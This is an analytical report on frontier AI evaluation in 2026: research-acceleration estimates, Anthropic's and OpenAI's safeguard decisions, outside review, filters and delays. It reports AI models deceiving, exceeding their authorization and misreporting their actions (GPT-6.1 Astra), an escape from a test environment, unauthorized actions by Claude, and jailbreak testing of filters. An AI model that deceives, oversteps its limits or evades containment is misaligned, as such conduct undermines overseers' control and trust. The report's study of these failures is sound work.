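Naam's post lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the Epoch index may not be the best measure to start from. This matters most where he compares the companies' internal horizons with a projected horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September. The projection is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts OpenAI's horizon at about 12 minutes, close to the rough figure in the table. But METR's best measured result in November was 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's horizon is always shorter at 80% than at 50%. The projection was therefore probably too high even for benchmark tasks, which would explain part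 of both gaps.

Critics also point out that some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, even a perfect agent can only just reach 80%. Impossible tasks affect the 50% figure much less. If one in ten is impossible, an agent needs to complete only 56% of the rest to reach it.

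The choice between 50% and 80% also affects how fast progress looks. In the table, the 80% horizon hardly changes between March and October, which fits Naam's argument. The 50% horizon grows more than two and a half times, doubling about every five months, which is slower than the 3.6 months METR found. At that rate, OpenAI's agents would reach a 50% horizon of 27 hours on the company's own tasks in about a year and a half. But two measurements can't establish a trend, and the 80% figures are particularly uncertain because they lie far below the two-hour tasks that the calculation starts from.

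One explanation for the difference is that agents fail at many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. From August to mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running finished models. If that explanation is right, Naam's 80% horizon mostly measures unreliability, which matters if a company wants to leave an agent unsupervised but matters less if it can run several attempts and keep the one that works.

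The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's study of Anthropic suggested that AI might have doubled the company's pace of progress but, as Naam complains, Anthropic had METR redact the most persuasive evidence. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic is far ahead.

The internal figures also have problems. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The success rate will understate progress if researchers assign harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. In OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026), from September, an AI classifier decided whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The times OpenAI gives for humans to complete tasks may also not match METR's. An OpenAI researcher already knows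 the company's code, whereas METR's contractors usually come to a task fresh, so METR could record a longer time for the same task.

It also isn't clear that forecasters have generally expected too much progress. In October, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. But a forecast can be right about benchmarks and still overestimate how much work a model can do unaided.

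### From completed tasks to faster research

Agents can contribute a lot even when their unaided success rates are low. In the September report, OpenAI said that more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The success rates above exclude those tasks, but the researchers still got their results. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in OpenAI's research organization. When asked a hypothetical question in the November survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents.

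OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% unaided success rate on much shorter tasks only because the definition allows for human direction and does not specify how often the intern succeeds.

On the other hand, completing more tasks may not speed up research by the same amount. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws a comparison with programming. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release new versions only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to specify as a task, such as deciding what to do next, and he expects that work to limit the overall pace. OpenAI's September data fit this so far, since high-level planning was a minimal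 share of what its agents produced. However, Narayanan's evidence comes from ordinary software, and he accepts that models' present weaknesses in research could soon disappear.

A developer judging whether a model could dangerously speed up AI research therefore needs evidence from actual research as well as from benchmarks. Only the developers have that evidence. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development, and Naam wants Anthropic in particular to release more.

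## How do developers decide when tests are inconclusive?

A developer with a finished model has to decide what safeguards to use even if tests haven't shown whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both handled such cases by acting as if it had.

### Safeguards just in case

In May 2025, Anthropic turned on the "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) safeguards in its policy at the time for Claude Opus 4. It thought the model might have the abilities that called for them, but it hadn't established that. The safeguards dealt mainly with people of modest means and expertise who might want a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. They included classifiers, which are automatic filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic judged that the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need ASL-3 safeguards.

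OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking in early 2026. It couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming, had reached the "High" level in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as if it had.

Developers can take precautions without a conclusive test. If there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, safeguards are justified when their burden is less than a tenth of the harm they would prevent if the model were dangerous. This approach therefore works well while the burden is small. Anthropic found the burden of ASL-3 safeguards reasonable, but warned that this might not hold for higher levels.

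### The "zone of ambiguity"

When Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it explained why its old approach had problems. It had hoped to be able to tell clearly when a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a bioweapon from start to finish. Anthropic would then add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. Instead, its models came close to thresholds without definitely passing them. Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers."

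Anthropic's example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high, either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous and soon out of date. This uncertainty led Anthropic to add safeguards to its own models, but gave other companies and governments little reason to follow.

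The higher safety levels also looked very hard for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights from theft. RAND said its top standard, meant to stop the world's most capable hacking organizations, was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still has to address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which considers together a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards in place. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" lists goals, and Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress toward them.

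An overall assessment makes sense in some ways, since a very capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker model with none. But no single test result now forces a decision. Anthropic describes the roadmap targets as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and one can object that the company weakened a binding commitment just as it was becoming harder to keep. With an if-then commitment, a company decides in advance what it will do, but if it weighs the risk after training a model, it already knows what it would lose by delaying.

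Anthropic replied that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose. It also promised to disclose gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Its argument is a good reason not to promise safeguards that no company can build alone, but a weaker reason to go ahead without them, because a company that can't build the safeguards can still hold back the model. However, the old policy was never as binding as it looked, because it let Anthropic decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

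### What was left for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model with a system card under the new policy. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic restricted the model's release because of its hacking abilities, though the policy didn't require the restriction, but the company still had to judge the other risks.

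The policy has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns helping stronger groups, such as teams of experts with moderate resources, make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the model had crossed the lower threshold, but this made little practical difference because it applied its classifiers anyway. It concluded that the model hadn't crossed the higher one.

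Before looking at the results, it helps to know what Anthropic would have considered "notable":

| Test | Notable result | Mythos Preview's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the average for experts | 0.574 |
| Experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 (lower threshold); a third of experts giving a 4 (higher threshold) | Median of 2; nobody gave a 4 |
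| Virus protocols that biologists wrote with the model | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors on average | 4.3 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Average above 75% of human participants (first level); average above the best one (second level) | Reached the first level on both tasks, but not the second |

The model did well on the automated virology tests, so the case that it fell short of the higher threshold relied heavily on human judgments of its work. More than a dozen experts red-teamed it and found that it could condense weeks of reading across several fields into one session, but that it tended to propose complicated plans over simple ones and rarely challenged bad assumptions. Several thought it helped most with subjects they knew least about, though one cautioned that people may just be worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

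In the protocol exercise, biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to write complete instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview, the newer model, averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6. Even the best protocol had two, so none would have worked.

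Anthropic had even less evidence about automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold for this capability if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic had previously used a set of research tasks to rule this out, but Mythos Preview beat the top human thresholds on all of them. On one task, it made language-model training code run 52 times faster; a fourfold speedup represented four to eight hours of human work. Anthropic published these scores for comparison but didn't use them in its decision.

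Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with Mythos Preview. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision, judged from conversations with employees that the model wasn't close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic gave examples of the model's failures. In one, the model finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance.

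Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so. METR (2026), which ran its own survey on AI use, considers surveys a cheap and useful complement to other evidence but warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

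### A trend that needed explaining

Anthropic also tracks how fast its best models are improving. It combines hundreds of benchmarks, many of them private, into AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares how fast scores have risen recently with how fast they rose before. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model marked the change. Saturation made this measure uncertain too, because few benchmarks were hard enough to place the model precisely.

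A speed-up of that size could have meant that AI was already doubling the pace of research. Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking it wasn't. It had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had worked without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. Staff had also reported several major research contributions by the model, but these turned out to be smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind.

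Another reason was a calculation. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this raised the overall pace of progress less than twofold, partly because researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas, and that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Suppose that progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, which is a common simplification:

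speed-up = (productivity gain)^*k*

If it takes a 40-fold productivity gain to double the pace of progress, *k* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 1.3 times. But if *k* were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the pace. The conclusion depends heavily on *k*, which is hard to measure, and on staff estimates of their own productivity.

The trend also couldn't show how much Mythos Preview would help build the next model, because any help AI gave in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It acknowledged that its judgments relied increasingly on subjective impressions, and that it had found some oversights late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model.

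### Do the published reasons support the decisions?

Critics had complained about developers' reasoning long before Mythos Preview. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, found that reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained why their results meant a model was safe. For example, OpenAI concluded that its o3 model was only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. Yet o3 did well on one of its four biology tests and matched or clearly beat experts on the other three, and OpenAI didn't say what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

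Stein-Perlman found similar gaps at the other two companies. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said one biology benchmark was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger, but it didn't repeat this warning in its report on the Claude 4 models.

He also argued that the companies were underestimating their models. METR had got 0.51 from an older version of Claude Sonnet on part of a set of AI research tasks, while Anthropic got 0.21 from the same model and only 0.24 from its successor. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind raised a model's score on its only AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Readers couldn't have worked out from the reports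 that the models were safe, though none of this shows that they were dangerous.

Risk Reports should help, because they require the company to set out a complete argument. In the first one, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and it provided little information about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It was reassured by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

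METR also noticed a gap in the argument. Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI might greatly speed up research before then. Within six months, this possible speedup had become the main question.

Meanwhile, the evidence on biology kept getting thinner. In September, outside reviewers examined what Anthropic had published about Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic already treated the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so the review dealt only with the higher threshold. The reviewers agreed that the model had probably not crossed it. But they thought the decision depended too much on a few specialists, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

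Even if none of three independent experts sees a serious danger in a model, up to 63% of similar experts still could, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 experts, that figure would fall to about 10%, but good specialists are scarce and need time with each new model.

The reviewers also thought Anthropic might have underestimated the model on an RNA design test like the one it had used for Mythos Preview. The model had two hours of tool use, access to a graphics processor and a million tokens, while people could spend two to three hours. A million tokens cost about $50, whereas a human specialist earns the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They recommended giving the model more computing power, or at least showing how its score changed with the budget. The test wasn't saturated, so it was one of the few automated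 tests that could still have shown a difference.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

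In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But they thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. The public report gave readers little reason to suspect that the decision was so close.

METR reached this view during a much larger investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October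 2025.

The main calculation used AECI and estimated a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the real figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

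Access to unreleased models mattered a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and had otherwise continued at the old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The internal models made that explanation much harder to defend. Some well-informed outsiders had also expected a smaller speed-up, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

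METR tentatively estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, which gives some support to Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview.

A rough calculation does not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, slightly less than the doubling that Anthropic gives as an example. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.6. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

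On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The policy allows this because it covers both observed and expected acceleration. Anthropic could therefore decide without settling whether its current models had already doubled the pace. The earlier practice was to wait for a model and then test it, which leaves little time to prepare if progress is speeding up.

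### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. Its reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and say whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

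Readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points where experts might reasonably disagree. METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic broadly accepts its conclusions, but outsiders still can't check the reasoning.

British MPs tried to obtain the full report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on December 4, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied that day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, same title). He argued that commercial sensitivity justified withholding the material from the public but not from a parliamentary committee.

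Byrne's distinction matters because the most useful evidence about faster research may often be the evidence competitors most want. Confidential access would let more people check it without making it public, but everyone else would still have to rely on what the committee was willing to say.

### Time and access for outside testers

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were unusual. Some testers told Axios that they may have only days with a model shortly before its release. This limits what they can measure and how carefully they can work. Before the release of Mythos Preview, outside testers gave an early version an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights, which the testers estimated would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. But the experiments took a long time to run, and Anthropic acknowledged that the testers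 had been severely short of time. It treated their results as a lower bound on the model's ability.

More staff or computing power can only partly make up for a lack of time, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If a test needs two weeks and the testers have one, they must either leave it out or report a score that is probably too low.

Access also depends on the developer's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the UK's AISI had tested Claude Mythos 5 by August, but that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September. In a written answer on December 3, the UK government said that AISI had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA: Anthropic*, 2026). Both accounts can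 be true, since an institute may test most leading models and still miss one that a company withholds.

Developers also decide which risks outsiders examine. Anthropic gave outside groups, including government organizations, access to Mythos Preview for tests covering chemical and biological weapons. It let outsiders review a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1 for other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. The September reviewers found this highly concerning because so much of Anthropic's own case was subjective. They suggested that, at a minimum, an outside group should see all the private evidence, be able to ask follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusion.

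Anthropic's new policy requires outside experts to review its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The experts must have no major conflicts of interest and must see all or nearly all of the text. However, Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and as of February none of its models met the conditions for a compulsory review, though it has run voluntary reviews since then. After an earlier one, METR's reviewers said that their methods wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game the process.

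## Does finding a hazard bring a remedy?

Suppose a developer's tests work, and they show that its model can do something dangerous. Nobody is any safer until somebody acts on the result. Getting from a finding to a remedy takes four steps:

1. Someone detects the problem.
2. Someone knows a fix.
3. Someone applies the fix.
4. Someone checks that it worked.

A dangerous-capability evaluation helps only with detecting a hazard, and any of the steps toward a remedy can fail even when the others would have been easy. Experts reviewed HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, for two years without noticing a serious weakness. Once an AI model had helped to find one, the designers withdrew HAWK within a day. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on the tests involved. When OpenAI shelved a new model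 in September because of deceptive behavior, it had no fix ready. And in experiments at Anthropic, one kind of training raised models' scores on a safety test but not on separate audits, so a failed fix could have looked successful.

### Flaws that somebody can patch

Hacking tests come closest to providing a remedy, because a test on real software can uncover a flaw that the software's maker can fix. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws on its own in a very wide range of software. In April 2026, it therefore released the model only to organizations that would use it for defense, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

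This head start probably lasts months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that they lead Chinese models by 6 to 12 months at most, with rare exceptions (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a patch that doesn't break anything else and publish it, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. A model speeds up the search for flaws much more than it helps a hospital install updates faster. If a model found 1,000 serious flaws a month and the people maintaining the software could fix 200, the backlog would grow by 800 a month. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who is slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

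Patching a flaw also leaves the model's ability unchanged. The patch makes a browser safer against every attacker, human or AI, but the model can still look for other flaws.

The US government has also taken an interest in restricted release. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A developer can restrict access to a model without knowing how to make it harmless, but people outside the chosen group then have to do without it, including those who defend less prominent software.

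### How HAWK was withdrawn in a day

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets the recipient of a message check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. A team that included researchers at Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica designed it to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The US standards agency NIST was considering HAWK as a standard and had advanced it to the third round of its evaluation.

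On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack that Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. The search took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

To forge signatures, an attacker has to recover the secret key, which means finding unusually short distances in a grid of points with hundreds of dimensions. The standard method, lattice reduction, works on one block of dimensions at a time. Larger blocks give better results, but the work grows roughly exponentially with the size of the block, *β*:

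work ≈ 2^(*cβ*), where *c* is a constant

The new attack needs blocks only about half as large. Halving the block size *β* halves the exponent, so the number of steps falls to about its square root. An attack that would have taken 2^128 steps, far more than all the world's computers could perform, would take about 2^64, which a well-funded attacker might manage.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack roughly halves the block size and withdrew the scheme on July 29. They could act quickly because other experts could check the mathematics and nobody had deployed HAWK. If banks and phones had already relied on it, replacing it after the same discovery could have taken years.

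Withdrawing HAWK left its designers without a working scheme, so it wasn't a repair either. In the same announcement, Anthropic described a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This attack needed no remedy because it doesn't affect the full version that people use.

### Containing what nobody can patch

Biology has nothing like a software patch. If a model can help someone make a virus, researchers may be able to develop a vaccine, but they then have to test, manufacture and distribute it. AI developers therefore rely on containment, leaving the ability in the model and trying to stop people from using it.

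In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners, starting with ones that defend critical software, and has the relevant safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 is for everyone. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers that react to four subjects:

- cybersecurity;
- biology and chemistry;
- distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model;
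- work that would speed up the development of frontier AI, such as designing chips for training models.

When one of these filters is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. Fable 5 therefore does about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 does much better than either. Mythos 5 is also slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. So two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the public filtered access to a model with somewhat stronger hacking abilities.

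Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that want chemical or biological weapons. It therefore can't argue that Fable 5's underlying model is unable to help such groups, and has to rely heavily on the filters.

### What the filters cost ordinary users

Because the filters react to subjects, a student with a question about viruses or an engineer testing the company's own network may get the weaker model. Some of these false alarms are unavoidable, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose that 10 in every 10 million requests are dangerous, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would catch nearly all 10 dangerous requests, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly a thousand for every attacker. (These numbers are invented.)

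When a filter raises a false alarm, switching to Opus 4.8 is less annoying than a refusal, so Anthropic can set the filters more strictly. But programmers who build Fable 5 into their own products don't get the switch by default. Anthropic reported that the model itself very rarely refuses harmless requests in several areas it tested, but this result doesn't show how often a filter passes a harmless question to Opus.

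Anthropic expects the filter on AI development not to affect the vast majority of AI research. The company had changed how the filter worked by June 11, two days after the date of the system card. Developers can quickly correct a filter that is too strict or too weak, as long as the model runs on their own servers.

### How testers try to break the filters

Safeguard testing checks whether containment works. Anthropic tested Fable 5's hacking safeguards using its own red team, AISI, other outside testers and a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses. It concluded that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

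This kind of testing has the same asymmetry as capability testing. One successful jailbreak shows that testers can beat a filter, but a thousand failures don't show that nobody can. If 3,000 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once:

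1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

The attacker's position is usually worse than this suggests. An attacker needs help with many steps to make a weapon, so one lucky answer isn't enough, and the developer may notice hundreds of suspicious requests and close the account. But if someone finds a trick that works on nearly every question, the developer largely loses these advantages. So the number of failed attempts matters less than whether skilled people had enough time to look for such a trick.

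A filter that is good enough for one model may be too weak for the next. If a new model could do ten times as much harm, its filter would have to let through a tenth as many dangerous answers to keep the expected harm the same. That helps explain why Anthropic could be fairly confident in its hacking safeguards in June and dissatisfied with its misuse filters by November.

A filter also works only in the conversations it is applied to. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off.

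### Why filters don't protect stolen or published weights

A classifier is a separate program that the developer runs on its own servers alongside the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model on other computers without the classifier.

A stolen model that was trained to refuse dangerous requests will still refuse them at first, but anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops. A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't improve the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.

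Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much depends on keeping weights secret, because a thief who stole the weights of the filtered public model would also have the unfiltered one. Containment is therefore only as strong as the developer's protection against theft, and RAND judged the highest of its security levels "currently not possible". The danger and the remedy are both known here, but no company can yet reach that level of security by itself.

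Filters still stop many people. Most would-be attackers can't steal a model's weights from a frontier AI company, and a filter may be the main obstacle they face. But a state that can steal the weights can run the model without the filters.

### A model with no ready fix

Filters aren't much use when the problem is the model's own behavior on harmless tasks. OpenAI faced that problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October 2026. In September, it confirmed that it wouldn't release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI saw high levels of deception and that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

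Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than the previous one on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do, and the other measured whether it reported its actions properly.

To remove this behavior, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model, because developers can't directly edit the billions of numbers that produce a model's tendencies. It would then have had to test whether the new training had changed anything else. The behavior may also have been connected to something OpenAI wanted. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. An agent that keeps looking for ways around a bug is useful, but it becomes dangerous if it treats security rules the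 same way.

OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If a new version does better on the same two evaluations, its developer may have fixed the behavior or trained the model to hide it. METR had this worry about well-behaved successors to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The decision is good evidence that testing can stop a release, but both evaluations measured propensity. A dangerous-capability evaluation would have shown that GPT-6.1 Astra was persistent and skilled, and OpenAI presumably considered those traits an improvement.

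### What has made developers wait

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed several things in the second half of 2026, for quite different reasons:

| Reported or announced | What the developer held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's frontier training | An escape from a test environment, and early evidence of a "Critical" hacking ability |
| Start of September | Some of Anthropic's training | Unauthorized actions by Claude |
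| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on tests of its behavior |
| End of November | General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Misuse filters that weren't good enough |
| End of November | Training of Anthropic's next model | A decision to require better security and alignment |

The August case is the only one in which the developer directly cited evidence of a dangerous capability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

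OpenAI had a partial fix, since it could secure its research environments and monitor more of its models' reasoning. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That overhead costs money, so a company has a reason to leave monitoring off wherever it thinks nothing can go wrong.

Anthropic, by contrast, paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions, Mills and Sabin (2026) report. They note that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed.

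The November decisions were Anthropic's most costly. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Safeguard testing thus delayed a release, as capability testing was originally supposed to do. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

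Separately, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. It planned to use the delay, at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

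### How much time a delay buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is so small largely because Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research. Its staff can keep improving their methods while the training run is delayed, then use the improvements when the run starts.

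Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it did so throughout the coming acceleration, the same forecasters expect that the full automation of AI research would come a median of about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would come four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which they expect would delay the two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

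In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model and got similar results for superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one, and this limits the delays. Gould and Bostock compare these delays with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

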